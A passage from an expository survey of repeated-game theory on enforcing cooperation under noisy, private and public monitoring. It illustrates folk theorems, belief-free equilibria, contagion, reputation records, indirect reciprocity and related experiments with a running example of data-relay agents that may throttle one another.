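Harsher punishments waste more of the gains from cooperation. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) gives the value of a *grim trigger*, under which both players stop cooperating forever after the first bad signal. With the same patience and error rate as here, each day there is a 19% chance that a false reading sets off the punishment, and the players get 37% of what permanent cooperation would give them.

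Punishments needn't waste anything if the signal shows which agent to punish. Suppose an agent listed as slow pays the other 60 points. Throttling raises the chance of having to pay from 10% to 90%, which adds 48 points to the agent's average payment and saves it only 40. False readings still lead to payments, but each agent receives as much as it pays on average, and both carry every day. In 1994 Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin used this idea, with shifts in future benefits in place of payments, to prove a folk theorem for noisy public signals. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi note in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (2004) that the theorem requires signals that distinguish sufficiently between the players' possible actions, and that it can fail for other plausible signals. For example, if the board reported only the combined speed of the two relays, the agents wouldn't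 know which of them should pay.

### Why the threat dissolves in private

Without the board, each agent sees only how quickly its own requests come back through the other's relay. This reading is also wrong 10% of the time, because the database is sometimes slow. Neither agent sees the other's reading.

Suppose both agents plan to carry, and to throttle for one day after each slow reading. Agent 1 gets a slow reading. Since it expects agent 2 to carry, it concludes the reading is an error. Agent 2 doesn't know about this reading and has probably had a fast one of its own. If agent 1 throttles as planned, it saves 40 points, but agent 2's chance of a slow reading rises by 80 percentage points. Agent 2 would then be that much more likely to throttle the next day, and agent 1 would lose an average of 0.9 × 0.8 × 140 = 100.8 points as a result. Agent 1 does better to ignore the slow reading.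 But agent 2 can work this out too, and if agent 1 ignores slow readings, agent 2 can throttle every day without penalty.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, proves a general version for two periods, in which players first face a prisoner's dilemma and then choose between a good and a bad way of continuing. If their errors are independent, both defect in the first period of every equilibrium in which each player strictly prefers its choice to the alternatives. The proof takes three steps:

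1. In such an equilibrium each player's first action is certain, so a player learns nothing about it from a signal.
2. With independent errors, the signal also reveals nothing about what the other player saw. The player therefore expects the same behavior in the second period after a good signal as after a bad one, and makes the same choice.
3. Since no signal changes anyone's later behavior, neither player has a reason to cooperate at the start.

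The result holds even if errors occur once in a million periods. If they never occur, cooperation is an equilibrium again, because only a violation can then produce a bad signal. The result is an extreme case of the problem with the two detectors for the copying tool, where alarms became too weak as evidence once violations were rare. Here the expected rate of violations is zero, so a slow reading is not evidence of one.

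One remedy is therefore for agents to misbehave often enough that slow readings are evidence of misbehavior. *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2005) describes a solution of this kind that Sekiguchi published in 1997. At the start, each player randomly and secretly chooses either to defect forever or to cooperate until the first bad signal. A bad signal is then evidence that the other player is a defector or has started punishing, so it makes sense to respond. But very patient players would rather wait and see than respond at once. Sekiguchi therefore splits the relationship into several separate games. With three games, the players play the first on days 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second on days 2, 5, 8 and so on, and the third on days 3, 6, 9 and so on, so the next round of any one game is always three days away.

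### Strategies that make beliefs irrelevant

Another remedy removes the need to guess what the other agent has seen. In a *belief-free equilibrium*, an agent's strategy is still a best reply even if the agent secretly learns everything the other has observed. Piccione and, separately, Ely and Välimäki found such equilibria for the prisoner's dilemma in 2002.

In the data service, each agent can randomize so that the other gains nothing by either carrying or throttling. Let *d* be the difference between an agent's probability of carrying after a fast reading and after a slow one. If agent 2 throttles today, it saves 40 points. It also makes a slow reading 80 percentage points more likely for agent 1, which reduces the chance that agent 1 carries tomorrow by 0.8*d*. Agent 2 is indifferent if

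$$0.9 \times 0.8d \times 140 = 40,$$

which gives *d* ≈ 0.40. The agents can therefore carry after every fast reading and, after a slow one, carry with a probability of about 60%. Each is then willing to follow the rule, since it can't do better with any other. In the long run both carry on about 94% of days.

This is more than the 82% under the public rule because the punishments are milder. As Aoyagi and colleagues point out, such strategies are also equilibria under public and perfect monitoring, so agents with a status board could use them too.

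Belief-free equilibria contradict Premise 3. In these equilibria, agent 1 sometimes throttles after a slow reading even though it is sure that agent 2 carried, doesn't know what agent 2 saw, and doesn't expect agent 2 to join in. The regress of "agent 1 must be sure that agent 2 is sure" therefore doesn't arise.

### Sugaya's folk theorem

The belief-free equilibria of 2002 applied only to the two-player prisoner's dilemma with almost perfect monitoring. Whether a folk theorem holds under private monitoring in general remained a well-known open question for years. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved one for games that meet these conditions:

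- There are two players.
- Each player's signal can take enough different values.
- The game is *generic*, which means that the theorem may fail for special combinations of probabilities but holds for almost all others.

The players don't need to communicate or see a public random draw such as a coin toss. As in other folk theorems, they must be patient enough.

An earlier version of the proof, which Sugaya (2011) stated for any number of players, shows how the method works. Players divide time into long *review phases*. Each player has a generous and a harsh strategy for a phase and, at the start of the phase, is indifferent between the two, whatever has happened before. A misunderstanding in one phase therefore can't undermine the next. Within a phase, players collect many signals before they judge each other, which averages out much of the noise. In the data service, for example, a relay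 produces about 10 slow readings over 100 days if it carries and about 90 if it throttles.

Players also have to coordinate during a phase, which they do by using their actions as messages. Each player sees the other's actions only through noisy signals, so even the content of a message isn't common knowledge. Much of the proof deals with this difficulty. For two players with two actions each, the 2011 version requires signals with at least six possible values, such as six grades of speed instead of "fast" and "slow".

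The theorem shows that enforcement is possible without public signals, at least for two patient agents. But it proves only that suitable strategies exist, not that agents would find them or choose them over the many other equilibria, including one in which everybody always defects. Strategies like these must also fit the situation closely. In the data service, if the true error rate were 15% instead of 10%, an agent would lose only 35 points by throttling under the 60% rule, so it would do better to throttle every day. If the rate were 5%, it would lose 45, so each agent would prefer to carry even after slow readings, and the punishments that deter throttling would stop.

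### Would agents keep to such strategies?

An indifferent agent has no reason to follow the rule rather than ignore it. Wolitzky raises the case of players whose preferences vary slightly from day to day. Suppose that on some days agent 1 loses slightly less than 40 points by carrying, and on other days slightly more. It would then carry when the loss is below 40 points and throttle when it is above, regardless of its last reading. Whether belief-free equilibria survive such variations is subtle and partly unsettled.

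Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, studies a large population where more successful strategies spread. Suppose many companies use agents that follow the 60% rule, and a few switch to agents that always throttle. The throttlers earn exactly as much against rule-followers as rule-followers earn against one another, because the rule makes every partner indifferent. But a rule-follower loses about 27 points a day on average against a throttler, while another throttler loses nothing. The throttlers therefore do better overall and spread until nobody cooperates.

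Heller proves that no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable unless it just repeats an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means permanent defection. The mixed strategies of one well-known alternative approach fail a similar test. Heller leaves open whether a new mechanism could make cooperation stable when private signals have independent errors. Earlier work by Sugaya and Takahashi found that, in general, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in how signals arise. Together, the two results suggest that defection is the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that is both evolutionarily stable and robust to such changes.

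A company could avoid the first problem by installing a program that follows the rule and can't reconsider. But Heller's objection would still apply to the company, which loses nothing by replacing that program with one that throttles.

#### When observation has a price

So far, signals have been free. Suppose instead that agent 1 has to pay for a reliable audit of agent 2's relay, and that agent 2 can't tell whether it has done so. If agent 1 is sure that agent 2 carries, it has no reason to pay for an audit, but without audits nobody notices throttling. Miyagawa and colleagues show that the usual belief-free strategies don't solve this problem. If defecting is always one of a player's best choices, the player can defect without paying to learn what the other did.

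They nevertheless prove a folk theorem for any number of players and any finite observation cost. Players sometimes randomize so that each one's best next move depends on what the others have just done, which makes observing worthwhile. They need to observe only occasionally. For example, an audit that costs 500 points averages 5 points a day if an agent buys one every 100 days. Higher costs require more patience. The theorem also assumes that players get some free private signals, however noisy, and can see public random draws. The draws give them a shared timetable for checking, but they never need a public record of what anyone did.

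#### A limit set by patience and precision

No strategy can work if the signals are too poor for the players' level of patience. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove that in any equilibrium

$$\text{gain from deviating} \leq \sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\times\text{detectability}\times\text{payoff variance}}.$$

Here δ is the value of tomorrow's points relative to today's, so the fraction is 9 in the data service. Payoff variance measures how much a player's payoffs vary in equilibrium. It matters because a player whose payoffs never change faces no punishments or rewards. *Detectability* measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. If signal *y* has probability $p(y)$ when the player complies and $p'(y)$ when it deviates, detectability is

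$$\sum_y \frac{(p'(y)-p(y))^2}{p(y)}.$$

With 10% errors it is about 7.1, and the limit has no practical effect. Now suppose that the readings are close to useless, with a slow result 49% of the time for a relay that carries and 51% for one that throttles. Detectability falls to 0.0016. If an agent carries on a share *x* of days, its average gain from throttling on those days is 40*x*, and the average detectability is 0.0016*x*. Daily payoffs lie between −40 and 140, so their variance is at most 8,100. The inequality then gives

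$$40x \leq \sqrt{9 \times 0.0016x \times 8{,}100}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x \leq 0.073.$$

The agents can cooperate on at most about 7% of days. If they valued tomorrow 99.9% as much as today, the same calculation would no longer rule out full cooperation.

The limit is the same whether all players see the signals, each sees only its own, or a neutral mediator sees them all and privately advises each player. Companies with such poor data therefore couldn't make enforcement work by putting the data on a shared display. The agents would have common knowledge of the readings and could act together, but the readings would still contain too little information about who had throttled. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse, but only for public signals. Cooperation is possible when these signals are precise enough relative to the players' impatience.

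### Nearly public signals and communication

Private monitoring is much easier to handle when agents usually see the same thing. Suppose the agents have the status board again, but agents 1 and 2 read separate copies that differ on one day in 10,000. An agent whose copy calls for punishment is almost certain that the other's does too, so it has good reason to punish. In the previous section's terms, the readings are common *p*-belief for a *p* close to 1.

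The strategy also needs a short memory. Mailath and Morris prove that if players' actions depend only on a fixed number of recent signals, and each player strictly prefers to follow the rule under public signals, the rule still works when signals are nearly public. The matching rule meets the memory condition because it uses only yesterday's readings. If the agents' copies differ one day, they may act differently the next, but they coordinate again once their copies agree.

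Strategies with long memories can fail no matter how small the difference between the copies. Under a grim trigger, for example, an agent that has read "slow" once must punish forever. If it then reads "fast" for weeks, it may conclude that the other agent's copy never showed "slow", and it would then rather keep cooperating. Mailath and Morris give a prisoner's dilemma in which the grim trigger is an equilibrium with public signals but not with any nearly public signals of the kind they consider first.

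Heller notes that cooperation can be evolutionarily stable when private signals are almost perfectly correlated regardless of what the players did. But a shared error would lead both agents to punish the innocent, as it would with identical detectors.

Agents that can talk can create a public record. In models by Compte and by Kandori and Matsushima, both from 1998, players publicly announce their private signals, and everyone bases future conduct on the announcements. Each player is indifferent between telling the truth and lying, so it has no reason to lie. Players still strictly prefer to cooperate, which is why Heller finds these equilibria more stable than belief-free ones. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) shows that *cheap talk*, which means messages that don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody, also weakens the requirements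 on the signals. Each player's possible actions need only produce statistically different signals for the others. The players can then sustain any payoffs that are better for all of them than those of an equilibrium of the one-shot game, such as mutual throttling. Such talk requires a reliable public channel, however, and over an unreliable network the problem of lost messages comes back.

Aoyagi and colleagues cite research by Harrington and Skrzypacz on real cartels for citric acid, lysine and vitamins, whose members worked hard to share their sales figures with one another. The firms also transferred profits through sales to each other, which worked much like the 60-point payments in the data service.

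When a fact stays the same for a long time, agents may learn it together without a public signal. *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games* (Sugaya and Yamamoto, 2020) models firms that see one another's prices but get only private, noisy evidence of how profitable a market is. In the paper's equilibria, the firms communicate their conclusions through their prices, and the truth becomes almost common knowledge over time. This result qualifies Premise 4 for lasting conditions, such as a relay that is permanently too slow. It doesn't help with a single act of throttling, which leaves no further evidence to collect.

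### Experiments with two players

Strategies for private monitoring are delicate, and Aoyagi and colleagues tested whether people can still cooperate under it, with 206 participants at New York University. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma that had a 10% chance of ending after each round, and participants then moved on to a new partner. One group saw their partner's choices exactly. A second group saw noisy signals of both players' choices, each wrong 10% of the time, and knew that their partner saw the same signals. A third group saw only their own noisy signal of their partner's choice. Expected payoffs were the same in all three groups. The table gives the results after players had gained experience.

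| | Exact | Noisy and public | Noisy and private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Rounds in which both players chose the same | 72% | 71% | 66% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and then seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |

Over all rounds, cooperation did not differ significantly between players with private signals and those in the public group, who saw everything.

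They didn't manage this with the simplest belief-free strategy. Under that strategy, the gap between cooperation after good and after bad signals should be smaller when signals are exact (29 percentage points) than when they are noisy (36). The actual gap was larger with exact signals (35 points) than with public noise (25) or private noise (30). Many players were instead patient with isolated bad signals. With private signals, about a fifth kept a running count of good and bad signals and stopped cooperating only when the bad ones prevailed. Another 27% always defected. They may have helped the others enforce cooperation, because when some players always defect, a series of bad signals really is evidence of defection, as in Sekiguchi's solution.

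Cooperation was also quite profitable in this experiment, where it gave the partner 3.8 times what it cost the cooperator. *Private Monitoring Revisited* compares several sets of payoffs and finds that public signals lead to more cooperation than private ones only when the benefits of cooperation are low relative to its cost. When the benefits are high, people seem able to cooperate without a shared history. But each player in these experiments had only one partner to watch and knew whom to punish.

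### Experiments with groups

Punishment can do more harm than good when the evidence is noisy, even if everyone sees the same evidence. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) had 339 students play in fixed groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, each player either kept 20 tokens or put them all into a common fund, and each contribution earned every member of the group 10 points. Everyone earned 20 points if nobody contributed and 30 if all did. In half of the groups, the public record listed 10% of contributions as "no contribution", and the players knew this.

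Some groups couldn't punish. In others, a player could give up one point to take three from another member, up to what that member had earned in the round. Under strong punishment, each point a player gave up took six from the other member, without that cap.

| Punishment | Record | Average contribution (tokens) | Average earnings after punishment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accurate | 5.6 | 22.8 |
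| Regular | Accurate | 12.4 | 23.7 |
| Strong | Accurate | 17.6 | 25.5 |
| None | Noisy | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Regular | Noisy | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Strong | Noisy | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With noisy records, regular punishment more than doubled contributions, but players earned less than those who could not punish. This loss is statistically significant in the paper's regression analysis but not in a simpler comparison of group averages. Strong punishment raised contributions enough to roughly offset its cost. With accurate records, groups with strong punishment soon contributed almost fully and hardly ever had to punish.

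False records led to lost points and also to fewer contributions later. Players who were punished after contributing became less likely to contribute in the next round. The effect was weaker but still present when a player's record had been wrong, perhaps because the player could see why the others had punished them.

These groups had common knowledge of the record, but acting on its errors still hurt them. *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) reports a later experiment in which some groups decided by majority vote whether to punish a member. These groups cooperated more and earned more than groups whose members punished individually, whether the records were accurate or noisy.

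#### Hidden means

An agent can also hide what it was *able* to do. De Geest and Kingsley, in *Norm Enforcement with Incomplete Information*, studied this with 19 groups of four, again over 50 rounds. Two members of each group received 30 experimental dollars per round and two received 10. All could contribute to a common fund and pay to punish one another. In nine groups, members saw each contribution and the contributor's income. In the other ten, they saw only the contributions, though they knew the group had two rich and two poor members.

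When incomes were visible, the groups expected everyone to contribute everything they had, and rich members gave 21.4 dollars on average. When incomes were hidden, a contribution of 10 might have come from a poor member who had given everything or from a rich one who had kept 20. The groups settled on a lower standard, punishing contributions of zero as if they came from rich members but usually not punishing contributions of 10. Rich members' average contribution fell to 12.6, and about 65% of their contributions were 10 or less, compared with about 25% when incomes were visible. Poor members therefore earned less, 26 dollars per round instead of 33, although they now carried out two-thirds of the punishments.

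De Geest and Kingsley contrast this with random noise, which players can't exploit in the same way because nobody can choose to receive a favorable error. A rich member could hide by giving exactly 10. Yet contributions in these groups were stable over time. Members could check whether everyone gave the 10 that all could afford, and they enforced that part of the norm. Similarly, if the companies in the data service agreed to carry as much of one another's traffic as their spare capacity allowed, but couldn't see one another's capacity, their agents might be able to enforce only the amount that the smallest relay could carry.

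## Enforcement among strangers in large populations

When two agents deal with each other every day, the victim of a violation can punish the violator directly. In a large population where partners keep changing, the victim may never meet the violator again, and probably no other agent saw what happened.

Suppose the data service grows into a market with many relays. Each day a program pairs the agents at random, and each agent either carries its partner's requests at full speed or throttles them. An agent sees exactly how its partner treated it, but not who the partner was or what happened in other pairs. The payoffs are the same as in the repeated game between agents 1 and 2. The table also gives them in general form, where *g* is the gain from throttling a partner that carries and *l* is the loss from carrying for a partner that throttles.

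| Agent's choice, partner's choice | Agent's payoff, general form | Agent's points |
|---|---|---|
| Carry, carry | 1 | 100 |
| Carry, throttle | −*l* | −40 |
| Throttle, carry | 1 + *g* | 140 |
| Throttle, throttle | 0 | 0 |

### A breakdown that spreads

In 1992 Kandori showed that even anonymous agents can deter violations by using *contagion strategies*. In the version in Pei's *Lecture 16* (2023), an agent carries until it or a partner throttles in one of its matches, and from then on it throttles every partner. The table shows one way throttling could spread among ten agents after agent 1 throttles agent 2.

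| Day | Throttlers meet new victims | Agents that throttle from the next day on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 meets 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1 meets 5, 2 meets 8 | 1, 2, 5, 8 |
| 3 | 2 meets 3, 5 meets 9 (1 and 8 meet each other) | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 1 meets 4, 5 meets 6 (2 and 3 meet, as do 8 and 9) | All except 7 and 10 |
| 5 | 2 meets 7, 9 meets 10 | All ten |

On average, the breakdown reaches all ten agents in 4.7 days. Agent 10 stops carrying because of agent 9, which stopped because of agent 5, which stopped because of agent 1. Agent 10 knows none of this, but agent 1 still loses points by throttling. If each agent again values tomorrow's points at 90% of today's, agent 1 gets a total worth about 390 points by throttling from day 1 on, compared with 1,000 if everyone keeps carrying.

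Strangers in a large population can enforce a norm without knowing who broke it or what anyone else knows about the violation, but the punishment falls on everybody.

#### Why a victim might not pass it on

The threat works only if agent 2 actually starts throttling, and it may prefer not to. On day 2, agent 2 would get 40 more points by throttling than by carrying, whoever its partner is. But if it carries for an innocent partner, that partner doesn't join the breakdown, so the breakdown spreads more slowly. With ten agents, this delay is worth about 40.5 points to agent 2, so carrying is slightly better. If the agents valued tomorrow's points at 99% of today's, the delay would be worth about 50 points. Kandori solved this by assuming that *l* is so large that carrying for a throttler hurts too much. Pei objects that *l* must become implausibly large as the population grows.

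*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) makes the punishment milder instead. Every day, all agents see the same random number, which determines whether the punishment continues. With probability *q*, agents that have been throttling keep throttling, and otherwise everyone goes back to carrying. Ellison sets *q* so that an agent is exactly indifferent about starting a breakdown. In the ten-agent market, *q* is about 71%, so a punishment lasts two and a half days on average.

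A victim then strictly prefers to spread the breakdown. When others are already throttling, one more throttler does less damage, because some of the partners it causes to stop carrying would have stopped anyway. For agent 2, delaying the breakdown is now worth only about 21 points, while throttling still brings 40.

The random number also brings all the agents back to cooperation at the same time, which matters because each wants to carry only if the others do. It contains no information about anyone's conduct, so it isn't a public signal in the sense used here. Ellison shows that very patient agents can do without the random number by splitting their dealings into several interleaved games, much as Sekiguchi did for two players.

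Increasing the population slows contagion surprisingly little. The number of throttlers roughly doubles each day at first, so a breakdown reaches 1,000 agents in about two weeks and a million in less than four weeks.

#### When punishing hurts the punisher

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives a higher immediate payoff, so a player can punish by defecting without being confident that others will join in. Trade is often different. In *Enforcing social norms*, Deb and González-Díaz (2019) consider buyers who choose between an expensive and a cheap product without knowing whether the seller has worked carefully. An expensive product gives a buyer 2 if the seller was careful and −1 if not, while a cheap one gives her 1 or 0, respectively.

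Suppose there are five sellers and one cheats a buyer on the first day. As far as she knows, the other four are still careful, so on the second day the expensive product is worth 1.4 to her on average and the cheap one 0.8. She has no reason to punish the next seller, and doing so would also spread the breakdown.

Deb and González-Díaz solve this by delaying the punishment. During a long opening phase, a cheated buyer carries on as if nothing had happened. When the phase ends, she believes that the seller has been cheating since the first day and has by now met nearly every other buyer. She expects them all to stop trusting sellers at that point, so she stops too. As in the two-witness game, she punishes once she is confident enough that others will, and her confidence comes from knowing how much time has passed rather than from any message.

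### Noise and persistent violators

Under Kandori's original rule, a single mistake eventually ends all cooperation. Ellison's version survives rare mistakes because cooperation resumes after every breakdown. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2023) examines what happens when mistakes are common. In its model, a joint project between two cooperators succeeds with probability *p*, and a project with a defector always fails. Partners can see each other's past successes and failures. After each failure, a cooperator has a fixed probability of becoming a permanent defector.

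This is the best possible arrangement if players live long enough and no pair ever defects when both would be willing to cooperate and better off for it. The share of cooperators is then

$$\mu = \frac{1+g}{2}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{1+g}{2}\right)^2-\frac{g}{p}},$$

and the average payoff is $\mu^2$ times that of full cooperation. With *g* = 0.4, as in the relay market, players get 83% of the full payoff if 10% of honest projects fail, and 56% if 18% fail. At 19%, the number under the root is negative and cooperation is impossible. Fixed partnerships lose less as noise increases, because there a failure can't spread to innocent third parties.

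Agents that *always* defect do more damage than random mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of being a faulty agent that throttles every day. The market then almost certainly contains at least one faulty agent, so under Kandori's rule the breakdown starts on day 1. Ellison's restarts don't solve this because, as Pei explains, faulty agents, unlike mistakes, are still there after a restart, and an agent that believes there are many of them may see no point in carrying again.

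A more forgiving rule doesn't help either, according to a theorem by Sugaya and Wolitzky that Wolitzky (2022) describes in *Cooperation in Large Societies*. Suppose the agents tolerate the expected ten or so faulty agents. If an ordinary agent starts throttling every day, the market looks just as it would with one more faulty agent. There is a 12.6% chance of exactly ten faulty agents and an 11.4% chance of exactly eleven, so the others can't treat the eleventh as a sign that something has gone wrong. They hardly react, and the agent keeps its extra 40 points a day. Every other agent can reason the same way, so in a large enough anonymous population, average payoffs are close to those of universal defection in every equilibrium, however patient the agents are.

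Sanctions must therefore target particular agents, which requires agents to recognize one another. Recognition isn't enough if any two agents seldom meet. In a market of 1,000 where each agent meets one partner a day, an agent meets a given partner about once every three years. A punishment that far away won't deter an agent that values tomorrow at 90% of today. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that cooperation also collapses in this case. Each day, an agent learns only how its current partner behaved, but it would need about a thousand such observations to keep track of everyone. A fixed number of extra observations per day doesn't change the result if the population is large enough.

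Sugaya and Wolitzky show that patient agents can cooperate again if they gossip, with partners telling each other their opinion of every other agent whenever they meet. In a market of 1,000, each conversation then carries 998 opinions about third parties. The amount of information grows with the population, and news of a violation spreads as fast as contagion does, in about two weeks instead of several years.

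Another way around the problem is to let each player see a few of a new partner's past actions, as Heller and Mohlin (2017) do in *Observations on Cooperation*. They confirm that a small share of committed players destabilizes earlier solutions, but find a combination of strategies that sustains cooperation in various environments.

### What a shared record has to contain

A rating platform provides such information without gossip, by attaching to each agent a record that partners can read. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), in which Kandori proposed contagion, also shows that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if its members carry suitable labels, such as a reputation or a licence. The difficulty is deciding what the label should contain.

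Suppose each agent's record lists only whether it carried or throttled. An agent that throttles a well-behaved partner gains 40 points today, so it must lose at least 40 points later because of the mark on its record. But agents are also supposed to throttle partners with bad records. This saves an agent 40 points, so it will do so only if the later loss is at most 40. The record looks the same in both cases, so the loss would have to be exactly 40. If *g* were larger than *l*, no loss would meet both conditions. Wolitzky reports that universal defection is then the only equilibrium in which agents strictly prefer what they do.

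The problem disappears if the record also lists what the partner did. One rule that works in the relay market gives an agent a good record if, in each of its past matches, either both sides carried or both throttled. Two agents with good records carry for each other, and all other pairs throttle. An agent can then punish a partner with a bad record without damaging its own, since both of them throttle. Nobody has to establish who started a dispute, because an agent that carries while its partner throttles also gets a bad record. This penalizes victims, but no agent is in that position if everyone follows the rule. A version of this result also holds when agents make rare mistakes.

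Punishing by refusing to deal is even simpler. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate has no reason to refuse, so if records list refusals separately from throttling, punishment won't be mistaken for exploitation. The records then need to cover only each agent's own actions.

Records also have to work when agents can change their names. If an agent with a bad record can register again as a newcomer, no punishment can leave it worse off than a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick's solution, as Wolitzky describes it, is to treat newcomers worse than established agents. For example, newcomers might have to carry traffic for established agents that sometimes throttle them. This discourages agents from starting again under a new name, but it also burdens honest newcomers.

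### Reputation without a shared record

Biologists study a similar mechanism called *indirect reciprocity*. One individual, the donor, can give up something to help another, the recipient. Nobody expects the recipient to return the favor. Third parties judge the donor by what they see, and later help those they consider good.

The simplest way to judge donors is *image scoring*, where helping makes a donor good and refusing makes it bad. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later studies found image scoring can't keep cooperation stable when donors make mistakes. Like a record of an agent's own actions, image scoring counts a refusal to help a bad recipient against the donor. Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for rules that also consider the recipient's reputation and found eight, now called the *leading eight*, that sustain cooperation despite errors. Under all of them,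 a good donor stays good when it refuses to help a bad recipient.

These rules assume that everyone agrees on who is good. Suppose instead that each of four agents keeps its own list of good agents. Every list starts with all four, and every agent watches every interaction, but on day 1 agent 3 mistakes a burst of slow traffic for throttling.

| Day | What happens | Agents bad in agent 3's list | Agents bad in the other three lists |
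|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 carries for agent 2, but agent 3 sees throttling | 1 | None |
| 2 | Agent 3 refuses agent 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Agent 4 refuses agent 3 | 1, 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Agent 2 carries for agent 4 | 1, 4, and perhaps 2 | 3 |

On day 2, agent 3 thinks it is refusing a violator, but the others see an attack on an innocent agent. On day 3 it is the other way round. Everyone has followed the same rule, and only one mistake has occurred. Whether agent 3 turns against agent 2 on day 4 depends on how the rule treats those who help bad agents. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* identifies this as the key factor in how quickly the leading eight recover from a single disagreement.

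*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested the leading eight strategies in a model with private judgments. Most were no longer stable once individuals sometimes misperceived what others did. Even when one of the eight evolved, cooperation could drop considerably if errors were common.

Noise is less of a problem when judgments are public. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) derives which norms are evolutionarily stable when everyone shares the same reputations, and the leading eight remain stable under several types of error. So the damage under private judgment comes mostly from disagreement about reputations.

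The table compares several ways to reduce it, assuming that the agent has carried every time and that each reading of its conduct has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

| How observers judge | Chance that an observer wrongly thinks it bad | Chance that two observers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses one reading of its own | 10% | 18% |
| Each requires two slow readings out of two | 1% | 2% |
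| Three share their readings and go by the majority | 2.8% | 0 |
| All use one shared reading | 10% | 0 |

The shared reading removes all disagreement but no errors, as with the identical detectors for the copying tool. Honest gossip reduces both. Requiring two slow readings also reduces errors and disagreement, but an agent that throttles every other day would then have only a 9% chance of a bad verdict from each pair of readings. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea of tolerance by replacing "good" and "bad" with finer scores, so that one misperception needn't change how an observer treats someone.

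### Why a victim may keep silent

Gossip and ratings both depend on victims reporting what happened to them, but some keep quiet because they fear retaliation. Wolitzky cites a study of eBay in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. It found that sellers often rated a buyer just after the buyer had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers rate buyers in this way.

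Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, found a less obvious reason that applies even when the victim has nothing to fear. In their model, agents meet in pairs at random times and choose how much effort to put into each meeting. An effort of *a* costs the agent $a^2$ and gives its partner $a + a^2$. If both make this effort, each gains *a*. If only one does and the other makes no effort, the other gains $a + a^2$. Agents can withhold information about past meetings but can't invent any.

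Suppose each pair among three agents meets just often enough that all its future meetings together are worth as much as one meeting today. If agents punish only those who cheat them personally, the highest effort they can sustain is 1. If everyone were forced to report everything, and the other two then shunned a cheat forever, they could sustain an effort of 2. Without forced reporting, a cheat might meet the third agent before that agent hears about the cheating, and cheat again, which lowers the maximum effort to 1.25.

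But that figure assumes that victims report voluntarily. Say agent 5 has cheated agent 1, who now meets agent 2:

- If agent 1 reports it, both shun agent 5 from then on. With only each other left, they can sustain an effort of just 1. Agent 1 gets 1 today and the equivalent of 1 from later meetings, a total of 2.
- If agent 1 says nothing, agent 2 makes the usual effort of 1.25. Agent 1 can make none and gain 1.25 + 1.25² ≈ 2.8.

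So agent 1 keeps silent and cheats agent 2, because once agent 5 is out for good, agent 1 has one fewer relationship to lose, and agent 2 doesn't know this. Agent 1 does so even though it doesn't mind punishing agent 5. It tells the truth only if the normal effort is no higher than 1, which the agents could have reached without any reports. Ali and Miller prove more generally that, with any number of agents, permanent ostracism never gives anyone more than private retaliation would.

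Forgiveness helps because it gives agent 1 a future relationship with agent 5 to protect. In Ali and Miller's solution, each violator returns to good standing at a random time that everyone can observe. With meetings as frequent as in the example, this solution beats permanent ostracism in any group of four or more. They also found a better scheme for three players, in which a violator redeems itself by working for a partner that makes no effort in return. They couldn't easily extend it to larger groups, because the members lack common knowledge of who is guilty.

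Changing the market can also get victims to report violations. Ali and Miller suggest that two parties post a signed, time-stamped notice in a public place before each meeting. Everyone then knows that the meeting took place, and a party that refuses to show what happened looks guilty, so permanent ostracism works. This requires verifiable evidence of what each side did. If only the time of the meeting is verifiable, violator and victim would both prefer to claim that all went well. *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (Ali and Miller, 2022) later found that honest reporting doesn't limit trade if only one side is tempted to cheat. In the relay market, for instance, a customer that paid in advance couldn't cheat the relay, so it would have no reason to hide what other relays had done.

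### Leaving punishment to specialists

If ordinary agents are unreliable punishers, a group can appoint some members to punish. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare the two arrangements in *Sustaining Cooperation*. In their model, producers choose how much to contribute to others, and *enforcers* can hurt a producer that contributes too little, at some loss to themselves. The enforcers punish without a higher authority making them, because they benefit from the producers' cooperation, which ends if they fail to act.

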